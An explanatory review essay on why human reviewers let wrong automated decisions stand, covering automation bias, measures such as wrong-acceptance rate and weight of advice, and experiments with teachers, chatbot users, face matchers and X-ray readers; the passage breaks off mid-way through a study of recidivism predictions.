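# Why people let wrong automated decisions stand: stakes, responsibility and other people's approval in human oversight of AI

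## What human reviewers of automated decisions are asked to do

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person actively monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. This description comes from *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Hospitals, welfare offices and employers use versions of human oversight, and *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

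Some human oversight covers many cases at once, as when a developer tracks a system's error rate over several months. The person closest to an individual case is the *reviewer*. An *automated decision*, or output, is whatever the algorithm or AI system decides or recommends before the reviewer looks at it. The reviewer then *keeps* that decision or *overrides* it with another. The arrangement has a *human in the loop* if the reviewer must approve the decision, or may change it, before it takes effect.

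This section also covers recommendations, even though a person formally makes the final choice. The EDPS argues that the process is in effect automated if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

### One wrong mark

Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, sums up the usual reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave schoolteachers in Greece a checking task of this kind. A teacher sees a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a label saying that the mark came from an AI grader. A list beside the exercise shows that four of the five answers are correct, so the work deserves 8. The teacher enters the mark she thinks it should have.

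She has to notice that 5 looks low beside four correct answers, check by counting, and decide whether to keep the 5 or replace it. Afterwards she may have to answer for the mark to a parent or a head teacher. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence for oversight in general, in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the effect of the intervention. The paper treats perceived responsibility as part of a person's willingness to act, and does not include answering for the result as a separate stage.

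Noticing an error is often harder than it is in the grading example. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the person has to spot them and read them correctly. The teacher's checklist makes most of this easy, but a radiologist looking at a scan with a region highlighted by software may have only a faint shadow to go on. The interpretation of any experiment on this subject therefore depends heavily on whether participants could see the error, could have found it with some work, or had no means of finding it. Keeping the error reveals much about the reviewer only in the first two situations.

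Deciding has its own requirements. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk by oversight:

- causal power: she can actually change the outcome;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see what needs doing;
- self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the job;
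- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. On their account, a reviewer whose stop button does nothing is ineffective and not properly to blame.

The Greek teacher seems to meet all four conditions. She can type another number, the evidence is in front of her, and presumably she wants to mark fairly. If she still keeps the 5, there must be another reason. Perhaps checking is too much effort, little seems to depend on the mark, she does not feel responsible for it, or she knows that other people have already approved it.

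*Felt responsibility* is how far reviewers see the outcome as theirs to answer for, and *accountability* is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. A reviewer can have a lot of one and little of the other. Accountability does not always lead reviewers to correct wrong decisions. The EDPS notes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right.

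### When agreement becomes a fault

A reviewer who agrees with a good system most of the time is doing the job properly. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%. The article raises the question of how often doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones.

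Suppose DocBot misdiagnoses 10 out of 100 patients. A doctor reviewing its diagnoses corrects 6 of those errors but also replaces 8 correct diagnoses with incorrect ones. The patients end up with 88 correct diagnoses, fewer than the 90 they would have had if she had accepted all of DocBot's. Her mistakes were the 4 errors she kept and the 8 correct diagnoses she replaced. She agreed with DocBot 86% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show whether she agreed in the right cases.

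*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Both occur, sometimes in the same workplace, so evidence of one does not refute the other.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Linda Skitka draws on her own experiments to define two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make an *error of commission* when they follow a wrong automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. Keeping the AI's 5 is an error of commission. If a grading system flagged suspicious marks for review and the teacher missed a wrong mark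 because it wasn't flagged, that would be an error of omission.

Skitka tested whether omission errors were related to automation by giving 80 students a simulated flight-monitoring task, half with an automated aid and half without. The aid failed to prompt students about six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18, although the gauges on the screen showed the problem to both groups. Ordinary inattention cannot explain a gap that large, since it would have affected both groups.

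Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a mistake counts as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but is just unlucky if nothing contradicts it. Their definition also excludes people whose workload gives them no reasonable chance to check.

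Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a "weak" and a "strong" form of automation bias. In the weak form, which they see as negligence, people follow the system without checking evidence they could easily have checked. In the strong form, which they see as deference, people know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. A teacher who never looked at the checklist and one who counted four correct answers but still typed the system's 5 have produced the same mark, but they probably need different remedies.

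### Two ways of measuring influence

The *wrong-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong automated decisions that reviewers keep. If a system makes 20 wrong decisions and the reviewer keeps 8, the rate is 40%. In Skitka's flight task, the aid gave six wrong directives to each student who had it. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate, but they followed 3.92 of the six on average, a wrong-acceptance rate of about 65%. Students varied widely, with 23.1% following all six and one student following none.

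A reviewer who overrides every decision will have a rate close to zero but will also overturn the correct ones, as the DocBot example shows. A low rate therefore doesn't prove good reviewing, and should be reported with a figure for correct decisions overridden. The rate also suits yes-or-no decisions better than answers on a scale, where reviewers can move part of the way towards the automated answer.

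For answers on a scale, researchers often use *weight of advice*. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a teacher marks an exercise at 8, then sees that the AI gave it 5, and settles on 6.5. Her weight of advice is (6.5 − 8) ÷ (5 − 8) = 0.5, because she moved half the distance to the AI's mark. It would be 0 if she stayed at 8 and 1 if she adopted the 5. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that studies of advice typically find a mean of about 0.3, so people usually favour their own judgment over someone else's.

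A participant's final answer may be close to the machine's because the participant started far away and moved towards it, or because they were close to begin with. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) argues that, when people predict with the help of a model, collecting a first answer helps tell these cases apart. Only the participant who moved gets a high weight of advice.

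The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero, a problem that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) raises in connection with pathology. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. A teacher who starts at 5.1, sees a 5 and ends at 5.4 scores −3, even though the change of mind is small. People fairly rarely move past the advice, doing so in about 6% of cases in the literature according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, where the researchers followed common practice and reset every value above 1 to 1.

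Averages are a more serious problem because they can hide how individual reviewers responded. If seven reviewers ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the mean weight on advice is 0.3, although nobody moved 30% of the way towards it. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, family doctors revised their estimates after seeing an algorithm's advice. The mean weight was 0.54, about halfway between their first estimates and the advice, but in 29% of responses they ignored the advice altogether.

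Weight of advice also measures how much advice influenced people, whether or not the advice was right. That influence is a fault only when the advice was wrong.

The published averages from the Greek grading experiment are not enough for either calculation. The teachers gave no initial mark, and Goulas and colleagues report the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair one. With an automated mark of 5 and a fair mark of 8, an average distance of 1.5 could mean that every teacher gave 6.5, or that half kept the 5 and half restored the 8.

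### Stakes, and other people's approval

*Stakes* are what is lost if the decision is wrong. Experimenters create them in three ways, which are easy to confuse because published papers tend to use the same word for all three.

- *Money for the reviewer.* A participant earns a bonus for each correct final answer, or loses one for each error.
- *Harm to other people.* A patient goes untreated or, in a laboratory version, another participant loses out.
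- *Importance merely described.* The instructions tell participants to imagine that they are deciding about a patient or a prisoner, and nothing happens to anyone whatever they choose.

Goulas and colleagues call grading a high-stakes task, which it can be for real pupils, but the stakes in their experiment were only described. No pupil received the mark, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey regardless of how well the teacher had graded. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the same teachers would do if a pupil's university place depended on the mark. A cash bonus gives participants a reason to check, but it probably does little to reproduce the fear of hurting someone.

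*Endorsement* is information that others have approved or agreed with the automated decision. Suppose the teacher learns that two colleagues have already approved the 5. She may think they noticed something she missed and take their approval as evidence about the right mark, which is *informational influence*. Or she may be fairly sure they are wrong but keep the 5 because contradicting them would be uncomfortable or harm her socially, which is *normative influence*.

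Both routes lead to the same 5, so letting her answer in private helps to distinguish them. If she restores the 8 once nobody can connect it with her, the pull was mostly normative. If she privately believes the 5 is right, the pull was informational, and whether she was foolish to be persuaded depends on what her two colleagues did. Their agreement is good evidence if they counted the answers themselves, but it adds almost nothing if they clicked "approve" because the software had suggested it.

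Weight of advice can also measure the influence of other people. *The Wisdom of the Network* (2018) uses the same ratio, with the average of other participants' guesses in place of the advice, so in principle one could compare the influence of colleagues with that of a machine.

### The claim to be tested

According to one common-sense account, people let wrong automated decisions stand for different reasons depending on the stakes. When little is at stake, they are indifferent and don't check, because checking takes effort and a mistake would do little harm. They care about the result when much is at stake, but they defer to other people who have approved it because they don't trust themselves, or don't dare, to disagree.

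Stated like this, the claim makes predictions about the wrong-acceptance rate. The numbers below are invented and show the pattern that it implies.

| | Nobody else has approved | Two colleagues have approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes | 60% | 62% |
| High stakes | 25% | 50% |

Raising the stakes with no endorsement cuts the rate from 60% to 25%, as it should if indifference was the trouble. Endorsement then adds 2 percentage points at low stakes and 25 at high stakes. If higher stakes left the 60% where it was, the part about indifference would be in difficulty. If endorsement added as much at low stakes as at high, people might well be deferring to each other, but the stakes would have nothing to do with it. (A test also needs some room for movement: where low-stakes reviewers already keep almost every error, endorsement cannot push the rate much higher.)

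Measuring how often reviewers let wrong decisions stand would not fully test the claim, because it is also about their reasons. If the claim is right, indifferent reviewers will leave the evidence unopened, while deferential ones will often have looked at it, or at least had doubts, and kept the decision anyway. A full test would vary both the stakes and the endorsement for the same wrong automated decision, and record what each reviewer examined before answering. No single experiment appears to have done this, so the evidence for each part has to come from separate studies with different tasks and kinds of stakes.

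## How often people keep a wrong automated decision, and why keeping it is easier

In experiments published between 2024 and 2026, people kept between a tenth and four fifths of the wrong automated decisions they saw. Carelessness explains only part of that range, because the tasks differed in how easily people could find the right answer on their own, and the researchers did not all count the same thing.

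### Four in five wrong chatbot answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report the highest figure. They gave 359 people seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example, a notebook and a pen cost $5.50 together, and the notebook costs $5 more than the pen. The tempting answer for the price of the pen is 50 cents, but the right answer is 25 cents.

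Of these people, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chatbot beside every question, which they could use as much as they liked or ignore. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation.

When participants asked the chatbot about a question it got wrong, they gave its wrong answer 79.8% of the time. They followed its right answers more often, 92.7% of the time, so they caught some of the errors.

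The 79.8% covers only the questions on which people chose to ask. They asked on 52.8% of the questions where the chatbot was wrong, which means that they saw and adopted a wrong answer on about 42% of them. (Futurism reported the 79.8% as coming from an experiment with 359 participants, but a third of them had no chatbot.)

People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The questions push people towards one particular mistake, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so many participants who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would probably have made the same mistake without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is therefore a better guide to how much harm the chatbot's errors did.

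That fall seems to come entirely from the questions on which people asked for help. They gave the chatbot's wrong answer to 79.8% of those questions, so they answered at most 20.2% correctly. To score 31.5% overall, they must have answered roughly 44% or more of the other questions correctly, which is about what the other group scored alone.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The results fit that description but don't establish it, because a participant who thought about the pen, arrived at 50 cents and then saw the chatbot agree had some reason to stop thinking. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% against 65.3%), but either surrender or a feeling of confirmation could explain that. Participants who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and those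 who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback on each question. They expected this to make people think harder and override more of the chatbot's errors. Performance changed overall, but wrong chatbot answers still reduced accuracy, and Shaw and Nave describe the protective effect as partial at best. Because participants received payment and feedback together, the experiment cannot show the effect of either alone.

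### Errors in plain view, errors out of sight

The chatbot users were asking for help with their own questions, but a reviewer more often meets a decision that has already been made, as the Greek teachers did in the grading experiment by Goulas and colleagues. In that experiment, the checklist made the error easy to see. Each of the 1,339 teachers saw one of four versions, in which a mark of 5 was labelled as coming from either an AI grader or a colleague and was either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (the work deserved 2).

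Teachers might be reluctant to change a mark from any source, so the colleague's mark is a useful comparison. With the harsh mark, teachers ended up on average 1.59 points from the fair mark when the label named an AI and 1.39 points when it named a colleague. The paper's headline result, a gap 22% larger under the AI label, comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. With the lenient mark, the label made no statistically significant difference.

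These averages only set an upper limit on the share of teachers who kept the wrong mark. A teacher who keeps the harsh 5 is 3 points away from the fair mark. With an average distance of 1.59, at most 53% of teachers can have kept the AI's mark and, by the same reasoning, at most 46% the colleague's. The real shares could be much lower, because teachers who only partly corrected the mark also add to the average. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers let the harsh AI score stand "notably more often" than the human one, but average distances can't show that.

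Most of the gap appeared regardless of which label the teachers saw. Seeing a 5, whoever gave it, may explain part of this, and some teachers may have marked the work strictly anyway. These two effects are hard to separate without a group that graded the exercise from scratch.

Megalokonomou suggests, in the article from Monash University, that the AI label mattered only for harsh marks because people read strictness as competence. The paper gives some support for this, since teachers' ratings of the grader's ability and responsibility statistically account for over half of the effect. But the teachers gave those ratings after entering their own mark, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated the AI grader less favourably than the colleague on average, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they deferred to its ability. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate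 degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to correct the harsh AI mark.

At the other extreme, reviewers may have very little information for judging a recommendation. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American high-school pupils had done in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, and received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that recommendations from both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. 108 participants had to submit the recommendation unaltered, and the other 184 could change it first. Everyone could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

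In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time. The worst quarter of the recommendations were off by at least 26 percentiles, and participants left 40% of these unchanged, compared with 36% of the better ones. When they did make changes, they adjusted the worst recommendations by less. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly worse than the 17.4 for people who couldn't change the recommendations.

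Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to serve as an "emergency brake". That describes the outcome fairly, but nothing alerted the monitors to large errors. Most large errors in this task involved pupils whose actual scores didn't fit their profiles, and participants saw only the profiles and never learned the scores. The 40% is therefore evidence of how people handle errors they cannot recognise, and tells us very little about whether they would correct errors they could recognise. Participants could also move a recommendation further from the actual score, so a change was not necessarily a correction.

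People who could change the recommendation felt better about the result. They rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, against 41 among those who had to submit it unchanged, and they chose the model over the human adviser more often. In this experiment, however, human review made the algorithm's predictions a little worse.

### Judging faces with a fallible machine

In a face-matching task, people look at two photographs of unfamiliar faces and decide whether they show the same person, much as a passport officer does. Most people are reasonably good at this but far from perfect.

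Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people in the United States judge 40 pairs of faces alone, then another 40 while seeing a simulated facial recognition system's decisions. They knew the system was right 95% of the time. It made two errors in each set of 40.

Half of the participants judged the first set alone and the second with the system, and the other half did the reverse. Unlike the other experiments, this one therefore showed the pairs on which the system erred both with and without its wrong verdict. Participants got these pairs wrong about 22% of the time when working alone and about 44% of the time when they saw the wrong verdict (both figures follow from the published group averages). Since there were only two possible answers, 44% is also the wrong-acceptance rate, and participants would have made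 roughly half of these errors without the system.

The 130 participants who had said beforehand that they trusted the system kept 47% of its errors, compared with about a third for the 30 who had said they didn't. This analysis was exploratory and covered only two errors per person, so the true gap could easily be larger or smaller.

The system still helped most people, raising average accuracy from 82.2% to 91.3%, but they would have reached 95% by accepting every verdict. Only eight people did so, while 15 got all 40 pairs right. Before starting, participants predicted that they would score 81.5% on average with the system's help, so they seem to have expected to do worse than the system itself.

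In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people a harder version of the task, in which the photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The system was right on 92.3% of the 78 pairs, and participants knew this figure too.

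Participants saw a wrong machine verdict 774 times, and in 138 of those cases (18%) they abandoned a correct first answer and adopted the machine's wrong one. The full rate of accepting wrong verdicts must be higher, because it also includes people who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong. Participants switched to the wrong answer more often when they were less sure of their first one. They did so 33% of the time when they had called their first answer a guess, 15.4% when they had said "probably" and 6.7% when they had said "definitely".

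Shorter viewing times didn't significantly increase the damage from wrong verdicts, although Hua and colleagues had predicted they would. But the experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time, so it had little power to detect such an effect.

| Study | Task | Wrong decisions kept | Comparison | Could people solve it unaided? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaw and Nave | Seven reasoning questions; 238 people with an optional chatbot | 79.8%, counting only questions on which they asked | They followed 92.7% of right answers | Sometimes: 45.8% right without a chatbot |
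| Goulas and colleagues | One marked exercise; 1,339 teachers across four versions | At most 53% of harsh AI marks | At most 46% of harsh marks from a colleague | Yes: a list showed which answers were correct |
| Sele and Chugunova | 20 test-score predictions; 184 people who could change the recommendation | 40% of large errors | 36% of smaller errors | Poorly: advisers using the same facts missed by 15 to 20 percentiles |
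| Carragher and colleagues | 40 pairs of faces with a system's verdict; 160 people | About 44% | About 22% wrong on the same pairs without the verdict | Usually: 82.2% right alone |
| Hua and colleagues | 78 pairs of faces, shown briefly; 129 people | At least 18% | 16% of right verdicts led people to correct a wrong first answer | Often: 65.3% of first answers right |

The rate at which people accept wrong automated decisions is a poor guide to the harm done unless it is compared with the error rate of similar people who never saw the decision. The acceptance rate was 79.8% for the chatbot and 44% for the face verdicts, yet access to a wrong chatbot raised the share of incorrect answers by about 14 points, while a wrong verdict on a pair of faces raised it by about 22. Teachers also left a colleague's mark uncorrected when it was too low, and the Swiss participants were just as likely to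 leave another person's recommendation alone as the model's, so a special respect for machines doesn't explain all of these errors.

### The extra work of disagreeing

Keeping a decision may take one click, while replacing it means finding and entering the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work discourages people from correcting errors. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly produced by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, and the other half also had to enter the correct value.

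Participants who had to enter a replacement value rejected fewer of the AI's figures than those who only had to click. They missed more of its errors, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' backgrounds. Perhaps searching for a replacement value sometimes showed people that the AI had been right. Extra work does seem to make people keep more figures, right or wrong, though Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak.

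The kind of error mattered much more. Participants kept 18% of the figures with the most obvious errors, such as a swapped digit, and about 23% of those that came from the wrong year or category in the table. Recognizing a broken reporting rule required understanding, and participants kept 69% of the figures that broke one, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth didn't noticeably improve their work, so laziness probably doesn't explain the missed errors. The bonus was small and few could win it, so this is weak evidence about the effect of money. Attitudes predicted performance better. Among the participants who had filled in a survey a week earlier, those with a low opinion of AI and automation missed fewer errors and were more accurate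 overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

In most of the other experiments, giving an answer took as much work whether or not people agreed with the machine. The Greek teachers had to type a mark whether it was 5 or 8, the chatbot users had to write an answer, and the people matching faces had to choose "same" or "different". Only Sele and Chugunova filled in the recommendation beforehand so that participants could submit it as it was, and their participants changed it most of the time. Agreeing therefore mainly saves thinking, because a person who agrees does not have to work out the right answer or become sure enough of it to contradict the machine.

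### Leaving things as they are

Psychologists have two other terms for people's tendency to take the easier option. *Status quo bias* is the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge causing harm by acting as worse than allowing equal harm by doing nothing. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, even though the disease carries a larger one.

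For a reviewer, both biases usually favour keeping the automated decision. The AI's 5 is already on the page, so status quo bias supports leaving it. A teacher who changes a correct 5 is responsible for the new error, whereas she can tell herself that the AI is responsible for a wrong 5 she leaves in place. Omission bias makes the error she introduces seem worse, even when both would hurt the pupil equally.

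One way to separate the two biases would be to make half of the reviewers sign a statement approving the mark before it takes effect. Keeping the 5 would then also be an act, which should weaken omission bias, but the 5 would still be the mark already in place. None of the experiments above made this comparison. Sele and Chugunova expected the filled-in recommendation to encourage rubber-stamping, but they had no group that started with an empty box. These biases plausibly affect human review, but how much is unknown.

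van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, come closest to measuring a lean towards agreement directly. They ran two online experiments, each with 46 people from the general public. Participants saw an X-ray together with advice such as "AI: Fractured" and pressed one key to agree or another to disagree, so neither answer took more effort than the other. In some blocks the advice supposedly came from people instead (other participants in the first experiment, radiologists in the second). The advice was wrong between a third and two fifths of the time.

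People agreed with wrong advice 26% of the time in the first experiment. In the second, they agreed 22% of the time when the advice missed a fracture and 10% of the time when it reported one that wasn't there.

The researchers then modelled each decision as a race between "agree" and "disagree". Evidence for each answer builds up at its own speed, and the first answer to reach its finishing line becomes the response. A person may agree because the X-ray supports the advice, so evidence for agreeing builds up quickly. But "agree" can also win because its finishing line is closer, meaning that the person needs less evidence to agree than to disagree. The model estimates the speeds and distances from how often people gave each answer and how long they took.

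In the first experiment, when the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated distance was 2.84 for "agree" and 4.57 for "disagree" (the units have no meaning outside the model). The distance for agreeing with wrong human advice was 2.58, so people were slightly more cautious with the AI. According to van Maanen and colleagues, the lean towards agreeing was 5 to 30 times as large as this extra caution. That would help explain how the same person can distrust AI and still go along with it.

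The estimates support this reading less well than the comparison suggests. A preference that people have before they see the X-ray should be the same whether the advice is right or wrong, because they don't yet know which it is. When the AI's advice was right, the distances in the first experiment were almost equal, at 3.90 for "agree" and 3.83 for "disagree". In the second experiment, "disagree" had the shorter distance, at 3.01 compared with 4.37 for "agree". Averaged over right and wrong advice, the lean towards agreement is clear in the first experiment but almost disappears in the second. Some lean towards agreement would have been sensible anyway, because the advice was right more often than wrong.

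### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple rule helps to show how the effort of checking and the stakes fit together. It is an aid to exposition and not a finding about how people think. A reviewer checks an automated decision only if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of an error as the reviewer believes it to be, L is the loss if an error goes through, and c is the cost of checking.

Indifference is half of the common-sense account of why people let wrong automated decisions stand, and simple arithmetic can illustrate it. Suppose a reviewer believes that one decision in ten is wrong and values the time it takes to check a decision at $0.50. If an error would cost $1, the expected loss from not checking is 0.1 × $1 = $0.10, which is less than the cost of checking, so the reviewer lets the decision through unchecked. If an error would cost $100, the expected loss is $10, so the reviewer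 checks. The expected loss equals the cost of checking when an error would cost $5.

The rule also implies that reviewers check a better system less. If a reviewer believes that only one decision in a thousand is wrong, a possible loss of $100 is an expected loss of $0.10, and she checks only when the possible loss exceeds $500. Because p is the chance of error as she sees it, a machine that presents its errors fluently and with a plausible explanation, as the chatbot did, can lower p without being any more reliable. L is likewise the loss as she feels it, so a teacher may have little reason to check a mark that matters a great deal to the pupil if a mistake wouldn't affect the teacher.

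The rule assumes that a check catches every error. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught only 31% of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. At that rate, the expected benefit of checking in the example falls to 0.1 × 0.31 × L, and the break-even loss rises from $5 to about $16.

Checking can also do harm. The doctor in the DocBot example replaced more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, such checking makes the overall result worse, however high the stakes. Something like this happened in both face-matching experiments, where the average person with the system's help was less accurate than the system alone. Higher stakes may persuade such reviewers to look harder, but the reviewers would also need to get better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones.

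The largest gap in the rule concerns errors that people see and still keep, because the rule doesn't cover what a reviewer does after she has found an error. Overriding the decision takes further effort, such as filling in a form or explaining herself to a manager. If correcting a mistake would take $2 worth of her time and the mistake would cost her $1, she may knowingly leave it. Having to contradict colleagues who have approved the decision could also deter her.

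Evidence that people knowingly keep errors is limited. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6% of participants who had received no warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results. They therefore knew the AI was fallible, but they may have corrected the errors they noticed and kept others that they missed. To find out whether people knowingly keep errors, researchers would have to ask them what they believed about each decision at the time.

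Hua and colleagues recorded more direct cases, in which participants had a correct answer and gave it up. Even so, switching was often reasonable. When participants called their first answer a guess, it was right 57.1% of the time, while the system was right 92.3% of the time. If the person's and the system's mistakes were unrelated, the system would be right in about 90% of their disagreements. Even when people called their first answers definite, those answers were right 73.9% of the time, and the system would be right in about 81% of disagreements. A person who follows the system in such cases will keep some errors that she had correctly spotted but still be right more often overall. The Greek teachers' case was different, because a grader's good record does not show whether four correct answers out of five are worth 8.

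## What changes when more is at stake

If people let wrong automated decisions stand because little depends on them, they should do so less often when more is at stake. Researchers have raised the stakes with small payments, stories in which a mistake would be serious, and staged emergencies. None of their experiments let a wrong decision injure anyone, so they rely on imagined harm instead.

### Ten cents a question

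*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some also had advice from an AI model, and the researchers picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

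In the three experiments that involved money, the advice on each question came from a fixed set of three answers that the model had given earlier. Of the 18 answers in total, 16 were wrong according to the researchers' answer key. Participants could recognise an error only if they remembered the film or looked it up, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone looked it up. About half of the participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer.

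Marcoccia and colleagues don't report the share of wrong AI answers that participants adopted. The nearest figure is the share of questions participants answered wrongly, which can be calculated from the published averages for correct and declined answers. That share includes people's own mistakes as well as those they took from the AI.

| Questions answered wrongly | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
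| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on request (812 people) | 55.1% | 45.5% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Advice on request, with a reminder of the payments at every question (843 people) | 40.5% | 32.4% | 87.8% | 76.2% |
| Advice always on screen, with the same reminder (853 people) | 38.4% | 33.6% | 91.6% | 78.6% |

Financial incentives reduced wrong answers by 8 to 13 percentage points among people with AI advice. Some of that reduction probably had little to do with the AI, because incentives also reduced wrong answers by 5 to 10 points among people without advice.

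When participants could choose whether to see the advice, those with money at stake asked for it less often. In the experiment with reminders, they asked for it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those with nothing at stake. When the advice was always on screen, having money at stake raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% and the share of declined questions from 1% to 7%.

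A participant who copied every AI answer would have got about 11% right by the researchers' answer key. Participants who had the AI and no money at stake got between 7% and 11% right, so as a group they did no better than copying. Putting money at stake raised this to between 14% and 17%, still well below the 27% to 33% that people got right without the AI.

In both experiments with reminders, money did nothing for the accuracy of people who had no AI. They got 27% or 28% right whether or not they were paid, presumably because ten cents cannot help anyone remember a turtle. Money improved accuracy only when there was wrong advice to reject. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the tables and the rest of the text agree on this.)

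In the experiment without reminders, people with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, but got 17% of their answers right. The payments made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought she was more likely right than wrong, so people who felt this sure had good reason to answer, even though doing so lost them money. In the experiment with reminders, the average participant with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

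Misplaced confidence seems to explain these remaining errors better than indifference does. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a weak model, but the stronger chatbots they tried often answered five of the six questions correctly. People used to those chatbots might reasonably have expected good advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their ability to do so. That fits the errors that disappeared when money was at stake, but most errors remained. The experiments cannot show whether people made those errors because they were unwilling to use their own judgment or because they didn't know better.

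### Paying for accuracy and paying for agreement

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that a larger bonus also reduced overreliance on AI in an experiment with 114 people. But people who rely less on a machine may also reject its good advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compares two bonus schemes with ordinary payment. On tasks where people did better than the AI, average reliance fell from 0.22 with ordinary payment to 0.15 under one scheme and 0.13 under the other. On tasks where the AI did better, it fell much further, from 0.73 to 0.30 and 0.52 respectively. Reviewers who respond like this will let fewer errors stand and overturn more correct decisions, as the doctor did in the DocBot example.

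Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that paying participants for accuracy made no difference. They had members of the public predict whether each of 50 real defendants in Florida had committed another crime within two years. Participants read a short description of the defendant, made a prediction, saw a computer program's prediction, and could then change their own. They knew the program was right 68% of the time, but they couldn't tell for certain from the description when it was wrong.

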